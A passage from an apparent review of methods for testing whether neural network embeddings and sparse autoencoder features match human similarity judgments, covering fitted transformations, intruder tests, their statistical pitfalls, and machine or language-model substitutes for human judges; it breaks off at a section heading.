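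A second experiment suggests why overlap may be a poor measure. Adding adjectives typically switched off 20% to 60% of the features that had been active on the noun. One would expect "yellow shovel" to keep the features for "shovel" and add some for "yellow", since a yellow shovel is still a shovel. If "shovel" activates 50 features and adding "yellow" replaces 20 of them with 20 others, the Jaccard index between the two is 30/70, or 0.43, although the object has only gained a colour. Individual features might still have clear meanings, but counting how many two words share doesn't reliably measure how much their meanings have in common.

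### What does a fitted transformation test?

Many of the highest scores come from networks whose embeddings researchers first adjusted to fit human data. The usual adjustment is a linear transformation, which replaces each number in an embedding with a weighted sum of all the numbers in it. This can stretch some directions in the embedding space and shrink others.

Suppose a network represents three things with two numbers each, the first for green texture and the second for being an animal:

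| Item | Before fitting | After multiplying the second number by 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Lizard | (3, 1) | (3, 4) |
| Leaf | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Dog | (0, 1) | (0, 4) |

Before fitting, the lizard's cosine similarity is 0.95 with the leaf and 0.32 with the dog, so the dog is the odd one out. After fitting, it is 0.60 with the leaf and 0.80 with the dog, so the leaf is the odd one out. The fitting added no information about the pictures. The network already distinguished animals from leaves, but that distinction had little effect on its similarities.

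The unfitted score therefore measures how the embeddings are organised, while the fitted score tests whether the information behind human judgments can be extracted from them. The two scores can rank networks differently. The percentages in brackets show how far each score gets from guessing towards a ceiling of 67.2%.

| Network | THINGS accuracy before fitting | After fitting |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 50.5% (51%) | 53.8% (61%) |
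| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 46.7% (39%) | 60.6% (81%) |
| SigLIP-So400m | 44.2% (32%) | 61.7% (84%) |

The first two rows come from Muttenthaler and colleagues. The third comes from *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, which used dot products instead of cosines. AlexNet has the highest score before fitting and the lowest afterwards. The first column is for readers who want to know which pictures a network's embeddings place together, and the second is for those who want to build a human-like similarity measure from a network.

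A transformation with enough weights might memorise people's answers. SigLIP's embeddings have 1,152 numbers, so its transformation has about 1.3 million weights. Muttenthaler and colleagues guarded against this by testing each transformation only on objects they hadn't used to fit it. The transformations also improved the match with the arrangement data, which came from other people doing a different task. This is good evidence that the networks contain the relevant information. Fitting the same kind of transformation to an untrained network would also help, by showing how much of the gain fitting alone could produce.

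The unfitted score arguably doesn't measure the network's "own" organisation either, because cosine similarity uses every number at its existing scale, whereas the network's next layer reweights them. A classifier's final layer is a linear transformation of the layer before it, and Muttenthaler and colleagues found that, for standard classifiers, the final layer matched people's judgments better than the layer before it. For classifiers trained on ImageNet, they reported whichever of the two layers scored higher.

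This is a good reason to be careful about calling any one table of similarities "the network's". But it still matters where a transformation's weights come from. The final layer's weights come from the network's training, so they are part of what a researcher is trying to understand, whereas a fitted transformation's weights come from human judgments. If researchers use a fitted transformation to show that the network organises objects as people do, they have supplied part of that organisation themselves.

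AligNet goes further and changes the network itself, so a high score afterwards shows that the training worked, but not how the original network was organised.

### Different categories need different adjustments

Using a single transformation for all objects means assuming that the same adjustment suits animals, furniture and everything else. Bavaresco and colleagues tested this assumption with a simpler adjustment called pruning, which keeps some of the numbers in an embedding and ignores the rest.

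They used Peterson's six sets of photographs and VGG-19, a close relative of VGG-16. For each set, they ranked the 4,096 numbers in the embedding by how much each helped to match the human ratings. They then added the numbers in that order and stopped where the match was best.

| Photographs | Variance explained by all 4,096 numbers | After pruning | Numbers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 34% | 60% | 869 |
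| Vehicles | 29% | 48% | 743 |
| Fruits | 8% | 19% | 626 |
| Furniture | 7% | 19% | 703 |
| Vegetables | 10% | 22% | 543 |
| Mixed | 19% | 49% | 928 |

These gains overestimate the improvement on new pictures, because the researchers measured them on the same ratings they had used for pruning. However, their earlier work did find gains on data not used for pruning.

The numbers kept for different categories were mostly different. Bavaresco and colleagues measured the overlap between two sets U and V with the Dice coefficient, 2|U ∩ V| / (|U| + |V|), which runs from 0 to 1. The coefficient was 0.28 for fruits and vegetables, and between 0.13 and 0.20 for the other pairs of single categories. They say chance would produce 0.04 to 0.1, and conclude that the sets overlap more than chance predicts.

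The reported chance figure looks about half as large as it should be. Random sets of 869 and 743 numbers out of 4,096 would share about 158, which gives a Dice coefficient of 2 × 158 / 1,612, or 0.20. The observed overlap for animals and vehicles was 0.19. The same calculation gives chance values between 0.14 and 0.20 for all pairs of single categories, so only fruits and vegetables clearly overlap more than chance predicts.

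This makes the difference between categories look even larger, but it could also mean that pruning picks numbers more or less at random. A second experiment makes that unlikely. The researchers took the more similar half of the pairs in each set, randomly split those pairs in two, and pruned on each part separately. The overlap was now 0.59 to 0.69. Some of this consistency may come from the particular pictures rather than the category, since both parts involved the same 120 photographs.

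The researchers also used each set of numbers to describe 50,000 other photographs. The fruit and vegetable sets produced similar groupings, but the furniture set's groupings matched the others no better than chance. So the categories seem to depend on different subspaces (sets of directions) of the same embedding space. Even within a category, the numbers that best predicted ratings of similar pairs differed from those that best predicted ratings of dissimilar pairs.

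Unfitted scores also vary by subject matter. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that caption-trained networks were among the worst on triplets decided by whether an object is a vehicle, but did well on triplets decided by whether it is an animal. A network's overall score therefore depends on how many vehicles and animals the researcher includes.

Fitting a separate transformation to each category would avoid having to find one that suits them all, but it gives the researcher more freedom to make any network look human-like. Each fit should therefore be tested on new pictures from its category. If a transformation has been fitted only to judgments of animals, a good score on animals is little reason to trust its similarities for furniture.

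## Can people's judgments show that a feature stands for one concept?

A network can match people's similarity judgments well overall even when we don't know what any one of its features responds to. To find out, researchers show people some items that activate a feature and ask whether another item belongs with them. People have to work out what the items have in common and decide whether the new one has it too. This is a similarity judgment even if the question doesn't use the word "similar".

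A high score means that people can distinguish items that activate the feature from items that don't, but they can often do this without knowing what the feature stands for.

### Intruders among words

The method began with topic models, which are programs that find themes, or topics, in a large collection of documents. Each topic gives every word a probability, and researchers used to judge a topic by reading its most probable words. Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, turned this into a test called word intrusion. They took a topic's five most probable words and added an intruder. The intruder had a low probability in that topic but a high probability in another, so people couldn't spot it just because it was rare. People saw the six words in random order and picked the one that didn't belong.

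For example, most people pick "apple" as the odd one out from dog, cat, horse, apple, pig and cow. With car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue and Zaire, they can only guess, with a one-in-six chance of being right.

Eight online workers judged each set of words, and the topic's score was the share who found the intruder. Topic models that better predicted the words in new documents often scored lower. A model could therefore describe the documents well statistically while using topics that made less sense to people.

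A topic can score low even when most of its top words share a theme, because one stray word can lower the score as much as having no theme at all. One topic's top words were committee, legislation, proposal, republican and taxis. The first four are all about politics, but seven of the eight workers picked "taxis", so at most one of them found the real intruder.

Chang and colleagues told people to judge the words by meaning and ignore grammar and spelling. This ruled out answers like "the only one that doesn't start with c", but people still had to work out from the words on the screen which aspect of meaning mattered.

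The choice of intruder also affects the results, though the effect was small in *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues, 2026). The study gave five philosophy students 330 sets of words from topic models of philosophy of science journals. The students did worse when the intruder was closer in meaning to the other words, but the correlation was only −0.145, so closeness explained about 2% of the variation. Adjusting for closeness didn't change the ranking of the topic models.

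### Choosing between two images

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, designed a similar test for image networks, using GoogLeNet, an image classifier from the mid-2010s. One side of the screen showed nine reference images that activated a feature strongly, and the other showed nine that activated it least. Two new photographs, one from each extreme, appeared in the middle, and participants picked the one they thought activated the feature strongly. Someone guessing at random would be right 50% of the time.

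The ten participants in the first experiment were right 92% of the time with photographs as reference images and 82% of the time with synthetic images, which a program makes by adjusting random noise until it strongly activates the feature. Without any reference images, their accuracy was close to chance.

A second experiment, with 23 people, varied the number of reference images. Participants scored 73% with a single strongly activating photograph and 91% with nine photographs from each extreme. Borowski and colleagues took the new photographs from the extremes because they wanted to measure the best performance people could achieve. Even so, the researchers were often surprised that participants had picked the right image, and couldn't explain how they had done it.

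In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) extended the test to 767 features from nine image networks. They recruited more than 1,900 online workers and kept 76,000 answers after quality checks. With photographs as reference images, workers answered correctly about 80% of the time for all nine networks. Their scores were no higher for larger networks or larger training sets, and were slightly lower for the newest designs than for GoogLeNet.

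### Elimination

Later work cast doubt on these comparisons, because people can sometimes find the right photograph by eliminating the wrong one. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which it is hard to say what the strongly activating images have in common, but the weakly activating images make it obvious that the feature doesn't respond to corn. If one of the new photographs also shows corn, a participant can pick the other one.

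To find out how much this matters, they repeated the test on two of the nine networks, keeping the weakly activating images but replacing the strongly activating ones with uninformative images. The replacements came from around rank 25,000 of 50,000 images ranked by how strongly they activated the feature. If people had been relying on the strongly activating images alone, their accuracy should have fallen to 50%.

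| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the original test | 83% | 80% |
| Accuracy with uninformative images | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| 95% interval for the uninformative version | 58.1–62.0% | 51.3–55.9% |
| Participants | 62 | 46 |
| Trials | 2,480 | 1,840 |

People did better than chance on both networks, by a larger margin on ResNet-50. They probably couldn't work out the answer from the photographs in the middle alone, since Borowski's participants were close to chance without reference images. They more likely relied on the weakly activating images. Knowing that a feature doesn't respond to corn, for example, tells people something about it, but leaves almost every other concept possible.

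Colin and colleagues subtract each network's score on the uninformative version from its original score. This leaves ResNet-50 with 23 points and ViT-B/32 with about 26 (the paper gives 27), which reverses their ranking.

The reversal depends on the method of correction, however. A network with a baseline of 60% can gain at most 40 points, while one with a baseline of 53.6% can gain 46.4. Dividing each gain by the largest possible gain gives

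ResNet-50: (83 − 60) / (100 − 60) = 0.575

ViT-B/32: (80 − 53.6) / (100 − 53.6) = 0.569

The two networks are now practically tied. Neither correction is clearly right, because people may rely less on elimination when the strongly activating images are helpful. It is safest not to conclude from ResNet-50's original three-point lead that its features are easier to understand. Colin and colleagues switched to tasks without a wrong option to eliminate for their own comparison of six models.

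### Intruders among passages

Paulo and Belrose applied the intruder test to features of language models. They trained sparse autoencoders on four layers of SmolLM2, a small language model with 135 million parameters. Each trial used four passages that activated the feature being tested and one intruder passage that activated only other features. Every passage was 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) long.

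They divided each feature's activations into deciles by strength. For each trial, they picked a decile at random and took all four activating passages from it. They marked the tokens that activated the feature in those passages, and about the same number of randomly chosen tokens in the intruder.

Paulo and Belrose did the human judging themselves. They shuffled the features so that the same one rarely came up several times in a row, and they didn't see which decile the passages came from. Their accuracy averaged 65% over 56 features, with roughly 8 to 20 trials each, and 78% for the strongest activations. Guessing would give 20%. Accuracy was above 80% for a third of the features and below 30% for about one in seven.

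Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model, judged the same features in 50 trials each. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores, which were mostly higher. On a smaller set of 40 features, two human judges' scores correlated at 0.87.

These correlations show that the judges largely agreed about which features were easy, but other people might not reach 65%, because the people who design a test know what kinds of features to expect.

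The random marking may also have made the intruder easier to find. If the marked words in four passages are all animal names and those in the fifth are "of" and "the", the fifth looks arbitrary even to someone who hasn't noticed the animals. Researchers could remove this clue by marking the intruder's words that activate another feature.

### Is one feature's score better than guessing?

An average of 65% over 56 features is far above chance, but a score for one feature rests on only a few trials. To test it, the researcher calculates how often someone who guesses would do at least as well. With n trials and a 20% chance of being right each time, the probability of k or more correct answers is

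P(X ≥ k) = sum over i from k to n of C(n, i) × 0.2ⁱ × 0.8ⁿ⁻ⁱ

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n answers are correct. Suppose a judge gets five out of ten right. The probabilities of guessing exactly 5, 6, 7 and 8 answers correctly are 0.0264, 0.0055, 0.0008 and 0.0001, and those for 9 and 10 are negligible. The probabilities add up to about 0.033, so the score is significant at the usual 5% level. Four out of ten isn't significant, because a guesser would do at least that well 12% of the time.

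The table shows the lowest significant score for different numbers of trials. The last column is the probability that a feature will reach that score if people can really find its intruders 40% of the time.

| Trials | Correct answers needed | As a percentage | Probability of passing by guessing | Probability of passing if true accuracy is 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 63% | 1.0% | 17% |
| 10 | 5 | 50% | 3.3% | 37% |
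| 20 | 8 | 40% | 3.2% | 58% |
| 50 | 16 | 32% | 3.1% | 90% |

With eight or ten trials, most features that are only moderately clear will fail, so a low score is weak evidence that a feature is meaningless. If people find a feature's intruders half the time, it still has about a 14% chance of scoring 25% or less on eight trials.

Testing many features causes the opposite problem. If judges guessed on all 56 features, with ten trials each, about two features would pass. A simple correction is to divide the 5% significance threshold by the number of features, which raises the requirement to seven correct out of ten. Even then, a score of seven out of ten is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

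### One concept or several?

Beating chance shows only that judges weren't guessing. A feature that stands for two unrelated concepts can beat it easily.

Suppose a feature responds equally often to French text and to legal text in English, and to nothing else. The intruder is a cooking recipe in English. The judge always recognizes both kinds of text and picks the passage that is the only one of its kind, guessing if there are two such passages.

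| The four activating passages | How often this happens | Chance of finding the intruder |
|---|---|---|
| All French or all legal | 1/8 | 100% |
| Three of one kind and one of the other | 1/2 | 50% |
| Two of each | 3/8 | 100% |

The feature's expected score is 0.125 + 0.25 + 0.375, or 75%. This is higher than the human average for Paulo and Belrose's features. A feature that responds equally often to three unrelated concepts would score 56% by the same reasoning.

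Even a perfect score on ten trials wouldn't quite rule out the two-concept feature at the 5% level, because an ideal judge would get all ten right 5.6% of the time (0.75¹⁰) with such a feature. Ruling it out with 20 trials would take at least 19 correct answers. Real judges miss things, so their scores for both one-concept and two-concept features will be lower than an ideal judge's, which makes the two kinds of feature harder to tell apart by score alone. Asking judges to write down what the passages share would help. For the example feature, some answers would mention French and others law.

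Displayed items that share one property usually share several. Zimmermann and colleagues point out that the photographs that most activate a feature for feathers will probably show birds, and therefore also beaks, claws and blue sky. Someone who thinks the feature stands for birds will get nearly every trial right.

The same thing happens with an orange, a lemon, a lime and a grapefruit. They are all citrus, fruit and roundish, and any one of these descriptions is enough to identify a hammer as the intruder. A tennis ball is a better intruder if it doesn't activate the feature, because "roundish" doesn't separate it from the fruits. But the judge can still succeed with either "fruit" or "citrus". The tennis ball may also make the judge think of fruit, since people give extra weight to the properties on which the options vary.

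*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) reports a real case of this in a model that predicts protein structure. Proteins are chains of amino acids, and the features responded to particular places in the chain. For each of 141 features, a language model, rather than a person, looked for the intruder among five stretches of protein with some amino acids highlighted.

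It found the intruder in 34.3% of trials. A simple rule that compared only which amino acids were highlighted did slightly better, at 36.3%. Seventeen features passed the test by reaching 50% with the language model, and 16 of them also passed with the rule. The judge could therefore have passed nearly all of them without considering anything else about the protein. (The instructions told it to start with the amino acids, which may have encouraged this.)

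One of the features that passed responded to the amino acid histidine, but only as part of a particular three-part sequence. The description "histidine" is enough to find most intruders, but it is too broad because most histidines don't activate the feature. Jedryszek and Crook recommend choosing intruders with the same amino acid to test whether a feature depends on context. For text, the equivalent intruder would be a passage that contains the same word but doesn't activate the feature.

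### Strong and weak activations

Researchers often illustrate a feature with the items that activate it most, and these tend to look more alike than the rest. In Paulo and Belrose's test, accuracy was up to 20 points higher for the strongest decile than for the weakest. For their clearest features, accuracy stayed above 75% even in the weaker deciles.

The image networks did worse. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated their test on two networks, asking people to judge less extreme photographs while still taking the reference images from the extremes. They first took the strongly activating photograph from the 99th percentile instead of the very top. That is still a strong activation, though about 12,800 of the roughly 1.28 million photographs in the collection would activate the feature more. Accuracy dropped sharply when the reference images were photographs and fell almost to chance when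 they were synthetic. The features that had been easiest to understand in the original test weren't reliably the ones for which accuracy stayed high.

The new photographs could belong to a different group of images that activate the feature for a different reason. Zimmermann and colleagues looked for signs of this in the activations and found a single smooth distribution with no separate peak at the high end. This suggests that the harder test is fair, but it doesn't rule out a mixture of concepts, since two concepts can activate a feature to overlapping degrees.

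Taking all four passages from the same decile can also hide a second concept. If French text activates the example feature strongly and legal text activates it weakly, every trial will contain only one kind of text, and the feature could score 100%.

Paulo and Belrose checked for differences between deciles by using five passages that all activated the feature, four from one decile and an intruder from another. If a feature stands for a single concept that is either present or absent, the deciles should look alike and accuracy should be about 20%. When the intruder came from the weakest decile and the other four passages from the strongest, Llama 3.1 70B, an older language model, identified it 51% of the time. When the intruder was a strong passage among four weak ones, the model was right only about 13% of the time.

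The passages that activated a feature most strongly had something in common that the weakest often lacked. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most of the features they studied can't be both all-or-nothing and limited to one meaning. A feature could still stand for one concept that comes in degrees, such as how formal a text is, but they found no clear evidence of that either. Anyone who labels a feature from its top examples should therefore check the label on weaker ones.

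### What the judges don't know

People can also fail because they don't know enough to see what the items share. Chang and colleagues removed all proper nouns from their documents after early trials showed that people needed "too much encyclopedic knowledge" to succeed. This made the test fairer to the judges, but the test no longer covered topics built around names.

Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, kept names among the words they showed people and asked whether people knew the words. People said they were familiar with most of the words over 90% of the time for two of the three topic models, but only 70% of the time for the third. The third model's word-intrusion score rose substantially when the researchers left out answers from people who didn't know the words, so unfamiliar words had been lowering its score.

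People sometimes miss the intruder even when they know the words. One topic from New York Times articles included bedroom, bath, taxes, market, listed, broker and weeks. Another included condolences, mourns, heartfelt, esteemed and board of directors. Only 23% of people found the intruder in each, barely above the 17% expected from guessing. But the first topic comes from property listings and the second from obituaries, both recognisable types of newspaper text. When asked directly how related the obituary words were, people rated them 2.6 out of 3 on average. Perhaps "board of directors" looked more out of place than the real intruder, as "taxis" had among the political words.

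One remedy is to use judges who know the subject, as Prouteau and colleagues did by hiring philosophy students. Borowski and colleagues found no difference between experts and other people, but their experts knew about neural networks, which doesn't help people recognise birds or plants. For a feature that responds to tax law or protein chemistry, the relevant expert is a tax lawyer or a biochemist.

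Sometimes researchers can check a feature against existing records instead. One of Jedryszek and Crook's features scored 42% with the language model, below their pass mark of 50%. But when they compared it with a database of known proteins, they found that it responded to zinc-binding sites several times as often as the amino acids alone would predict.

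## Can computed similarity replace human judges?

Human judges are too expensive to use on more than a tiny share of a network's features. The study of 767 image features by Zimmermann and colleagues cost at least $12,000, or about $16 per feature. A follow-up, *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024), computed scores for more than 70 million features in 835 image networks, in about 1,000 hours on a graphics processor. At $16 per feature, human judges would have cost over a billion dollars.

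Simple properties of a feature's activity don't seem to be enough to replace human judges. Zimmermann and colleagues found no meaningful relation between how easily people understand a feature and whether it responds to few images or to a small patch within an image. Most substitutes for human judges of image features therefore compute how similar the images are. For text, researchers usually use a language model.

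### Replacing the person with a formula

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel kept the earlier test, in which people use a feature's reference images to choose between two new photographs. Call the strongly activating references E⁺, the weakly activating ones E⁻, the right photograph q⁺ and the wrong one q⁻. A program computes the average similarity s between each photograph and each group, and then

D = [s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)] − [s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)]

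p = 1 / (1 + exp(−D/0.16))

Here p is the estimated probability of a correct choice. Its average over 20 trials is the feature's machine interpretability score. (The paper multiplies D by 0.16, but then p could never exceed about 0.65, and some groups of features average 0.99, so 0.16 is presumably a divisor.)

Suppose the right photograph has an average similarity of 0.60 to the strong images and 0.35 to the weak ones, while the wrong photograph has 0.30 and 0.40. D is then 0.25 + 0.10 = 0.35, and p is 0.90.

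The formula also rewards elimination, the shortcut that Colin and colleagues found in people's answers. Suppose the right photograph has a similarity of 0.30 to both groups, while the wrong photograph and the weak images all show corn. If the wrong photograph's similarity is 0.30 to the images that activate the feature and 0.60 to the weak ones, D is 0.30 and p is 0.87, even though the right photograph is no more similar to the first group than to the second. The score can match people's answers partly because the human test has the same fault.

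Computed similarity scores agree closely with human scores, with a correlation of 0.80 on features that people had already rated. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel estimate that the highest achievable correlation was 0.82, because only about 30 people had rated each feature.

They also made predictions before collecting new human data, which is a stronger test. In each of two networks, they picked the 42 untested features with the highest machine scores and the 42 with the lowest. As predicted, 236 new participants did better on the first group than on randomly chosen features, and worse on the second. The correlation was 0.85, though testing only extreme cases makes a high correlation easier to get.

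The choice of similarity measure matters a lot for single features. The table compares three measures, each computed from the embeddings of image networks.

| Similarity measure | Correlation with human scores, single features | Correlation with human scores, averages |
|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| DISTS | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| DreamSim | 0.80 | 0.98 |

The averages cover 14 combinations of network and test setting and hide the differences between the measures. They are also less impressive than they look, because all nine networks scored about the same in the standard test. Much of the correlation therefore probably comes from the harder versions of the test, which lowered both human and machine scores.

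### The human judgments inside DreamSim

DreamSim, the measure that Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel chose, was itself trained on human judgments. It combines embeddings from several image networks and compares two images by cosine similarity. Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023), in *DreamSim*, fine-tuned those networks on NIGHTS, a collection of 20,000 triplets of synthetic images for which people judged which of two images was more similar to a reference. An image generator made the images in each triplet from a prompt that named only a category, so they differed in things like pose, colour, layout and the number of objects.

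Fu and colleagues wanted judgments that were nearly automatic and shared by everyone, so they kept only triplets in NIGHTS on which different people answered consistently. DreamSim predicts 96% of these judgments. This score isn't comparable to the roughly 60% that good networks reach on THINGS, because guessing scores 50% on NIGHTS and the ceiling should be close to 100% now that the disputed triplets are gone.

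The filter makes sense for a measure of quick visual impressions, but it leaves DreamSim with little evidence about cases in which one person judges by colour and another by use. *When does perceptual alignment benefit vision representations* reports that fitting networks to NIGHTS improved several of them on many standard tasks but made them worse at some natural-image tasks they had been good at.

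### How alike are a feature's images?

Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, measure directly how similar a feature's images are to each other. A separate image network, usually DINOv2, supplies an embedding for each image, and s_nm is the cosine similarity of images n and m. They rescale the feature's activations to run from 0 to 1 and call the result a_n. The monosemanticity score is an average similarity in which pairs count for more if both images activate the feature strongly:

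MS = Σ a_n a_m s_nm / Σ a_n a_m

Both sums run over all pairs of different images. (The printed formula divides by the number of pairs instead, which doesn't fit the reported scores near 1.)

Suppose two parrots have activations of 1 and 0.8, and a phone has 0.1. The parrots' similarity to each other is 0.9, and each parrot's similarity to the phone is 0.1. The pairs' weights are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.08, so the score is 0.738/0.98, or 0.75. If the phone's activation were 1, the score would fall to 0.35.

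Pach and colleagues checked the score against human judgment by showing people the top 16 images for each of two features and asking which set looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". They collected three answers for each of 1,000 pairs of features, from 71 people in total. The majority answer agreed with the score 79% of the time. Agreement was only 56% when the two features' scores differed by less than 0.1, and rose to well over 90% for the largest differences.

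The 79% agreement depends on the mix of pairs, since Pach and colleagues deliberately included about as many pairs with large score differences as with small ones. In one of their better autoencoders, scores averaged 0.23 with a standard deviation of 0.19, so two features picked at random would typically differ by about 0.2. At that difference, people agreed with the score roughly 70% of the time.

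The score also makes sparse autoencoders look much better than the original network. In the last layer of CLIP, the original neurons averaged 0.01, while the autoencoders' features averaged between 0.12 and 0.23. But the formula would give nearly any original neuron a low score. These neurons respond to some degree to almost every image, so most images have a middling activation after rescaling. A set of 50,000 images has 1.25 billion pairs, and the 120 pairs among the top 16 images hardly affect the average. A neuron whose top 16 images all show koalas could still score about 0.01.

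By contrast, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel found no systematic difference between original layers and sparse autoencoders using the machine interpretability score, which is based only on extreme images. The two studies used different networks and autoencoders, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Still, researchers asking whether sparse autoencoders make image features easier for people to understand shouldn't rely on either score alone.

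An average similarity can also fail to show that a feature's images contain two distinct concepts. If half the images are parrots and half are phones, with similarities of 0.9 within each group and 0.1 between them, the average is about 0.5. A feature whose images are all loosely alike could score the same. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens (2025)* therefore measures separately how clear a feature's common theme is and whether its examples contain several distinct meanings.

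### Predicting similarity from dimensions

Researchers can also estimate how similar people would find new images without training a similarity measure directly. They start with 49 dimensions fitted to the first THINGS judgments. For each dimension, they fit a linear formula that predicts the objects' values from a network's embeddings. They then apply the formulas to each new image and use the resulting 49 values to compute similarities with the odd-one-out model described earlier.

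For varied sets of new objects, these predictions have correlated with human similarities at up to about 0.90, or up to about 0.84 when the human similarities came from a different kind of task. For sets from a single category, such as furniture or vegetables, the best correlation was 0.54. This is unsurprising because dimensions that separate chairs from dogs may not help determine which two chairs are most alike. A substitute that works well on mixed objects may therefore fail on the images for a feature that responds only to chairs.

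### Language models as judges

Paulo and Belrose found that a language model's intruder scores ranked features much as people's scores did, but most automatic scoring of text features uses written descriptions. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation (2026)*, current practice comes mainly from two systems. In OpenAI's method from 2023, GPT-4 reads a description of a feature and predicts how strongly the feature will respond to each word. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. EleutherAI's Delphi system cut the cost by a factor of about 150 by using open models and asking only whether a passage will activate the feature.

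In a variant called fuzzing, the judge sees passages with some words marked and decides whether the marked words fit the description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that a judge could do this well without reading the description. In stored tests for 500 features of GPT-2 small, 91% of the activating passages had the strongest activation exactly in the middle. A rule that answered "yes" whenever the middle word was marked had an accuracy of 0.979, averaged over activating and non-activating passages, compared with 0.838 for the language models.

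Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the program's code, because the stored tests didn't include them. If the marks in the non-activating passages were placed at random instead, the rule would score 0.88. There is little sign that the language models used the shortcut, since they rarely made the same mistake in the few cases where the rule gave the wrong answer. Still, a high score doesn't by itself show that the judge used the description.

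A judge can also fail for trivial reasons. Jedryszek and Crook tested their language model on 20 protein features that each picked out one amino acid. It found the intruder 17% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, when they limited its answers to 16 tokens, and 97% of the time when they allowed 512. Without these known cases, they might have concluded that the features were meaningless.

### How 97.3% agreement can mean a correlation of 0.74

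*C2R* (Jin, Wang et al., 2026) used GPT-5-mini to compare ways of training sparse autoencoders. A language model read 15 passages and described each feature, then GPT-5-mini predicted which of 15 new passages would activate it. The feature's score was the share of correct predictions. Three people did both steps for 30 features, making 450 predictions each. On average, 97.3% of their predictions matched GPT-5-mini's, but the correlation between human and machine feature scores was only 0.74.

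Both figures can be right because the first is about single predictions and the second about differences between features. About 12 of a person's 450 predictions differed from GPT-5-mini's. Whenever they differed, one was right and the other wrong, so a single mismatch moved the two scores for that feature apart by 1/15, or 0.067.

Suppose the 12 mismatches fell on 12 different features, half in each direction. The average squared difference between the human and machine scores is then (12/30) × 0.067², or about 0.0018. If both sets of scores have the same standard deviation σ, the correlation is

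r = 1 − 0.0018 / (2σ²)

| Standard deviation of the features' scores | Correlation with 97.3% of predictions matching |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.64 |
| 0.06 | 0.75 |
| 0.10 | 0.91 |
| 0.20 | 0.98 |

We would expect the reported correlation of 0.74 if the scores varied by slightly less than one answer in 15. That much variation is plausible, since every training method averaged between 0.88 and 0.92. Most features were easy, so a few mismatches were enough to disrupt their ranking. Correcting the match rate for chance, as kappa does, wouldn't reveal this.

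GPT-5-mini therefore predicts a person's answers on these passages well, but it is a weaker substitute for people when deciding which features are clearest. It's hard to say how much weaker, because the correlation ranged from 0.63 to 0.86 across the three people, and Jin and colleagues don't report how well the people's scores correlated with one another.

They also had GPT-5 score the same features, and it ranked all five training methods in the same order as GPT-5-mini did. But the top two methods differed by only 0.003 under GPT-5-mini, or about one answer for every 21 features, and they were practically tied when Jin and colleagues trained four of the methods five times each. Agreement between two judges therefore doesn't show that a ranking would hold for a new set of features.

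### Circular evidence

A measure trained on human judgments depends on who made them and under what conditions. It can't reflect whether a different group would have judged by other attributes, or whether the same group would have answered differently with other pictures on the screen. Testing it on more judgments from the same collection won't expose this problem, because the same influences shaped those judgments too. DreamSim's 96% on NIGHTS is limited evidence for this reason. Its success in predicting people's scores for network features is better evidence, because those people were doing a different task with different images.

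The remedy is to collect test judgments that differ from the training judgments in one respect at a time, such as the population, the instructions or the range of items. If the measure's accuracy falls much further below the noise ceiling for one group of judges than for another, it has learned something specific to its original judges. Researchers should also put disputed items back into the test, since a measure can look nearly perfect on triplets chosen because judges agreed on them.

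A measure drawn from a network can be circular in another way. The classifier discussed earlier placed lizards near plants with similar textures. If researchers used its embeddings to score features, a feature that responded to both lizards and leaves would appear to have one clear meaning. Another network that grouped lizards with plants would get high scores for such features, while a network that grouped lizards with dogs would get lower ones. People might prefer the network that grouped lizards with dogs, because they see a lizard and a leaf as different things.

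*But Are These Images Conceptually Similar?* (Roberts, Velioglu and colleagues, 2026) presents a similarity measure that shares its network's blind spots. The measure compares images using the sparse autoencoder features of DINOv3, and users can change how much each feature counts. A photograph and its greyscale copy score 0.997 out of 1, and a photograph and its negative score 0.956. Roberts and colleagues attribute these scores to the network's embeddings and leave a comparison with human judgments to future work. Using such a measure to decide whether DINOv3's features make sense would be close to circular, because the measure is computed from those features.

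Swapping in a different network is an easy check. Pach and colleagues replaced DINOv2 with a smaller version of CLIP, although they were evaluating CLIP itself. The original neurons' average score rose from 0.01 to 0.48, so you need to know which network produced a score to interpret it. But the sparse autoencoders still scored higher, and both versions matched human judgments about equally often. That is reasonable evidence that the result doesn't depend on a bias from using one CLIP model to score another. It doesn't rule out a bias that both networks share, or the problem with middling activations, which comes from the formula.

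Only people can settle such cases, but they need to judge only the features on which two substitutes disagree most, where each answer is most informative. For language models, Chen recommends reporting the best score that a rule can get without reading the description, and repeating the test with the descriptions shuffled among features. One model's correlation with actual activations was 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so the model was clearly using the descriptions.

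All these checks need to be repeated if anyone starts training networks for a high score. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel hope that their score will help others build more interpretable networks, but they warn that networks trained this way might score very well and still be hard for people to understand. A correlation of 0.80 on ordinary features may not hold for features trained to raise the score.

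### Ranking methods with an imperfect substitute

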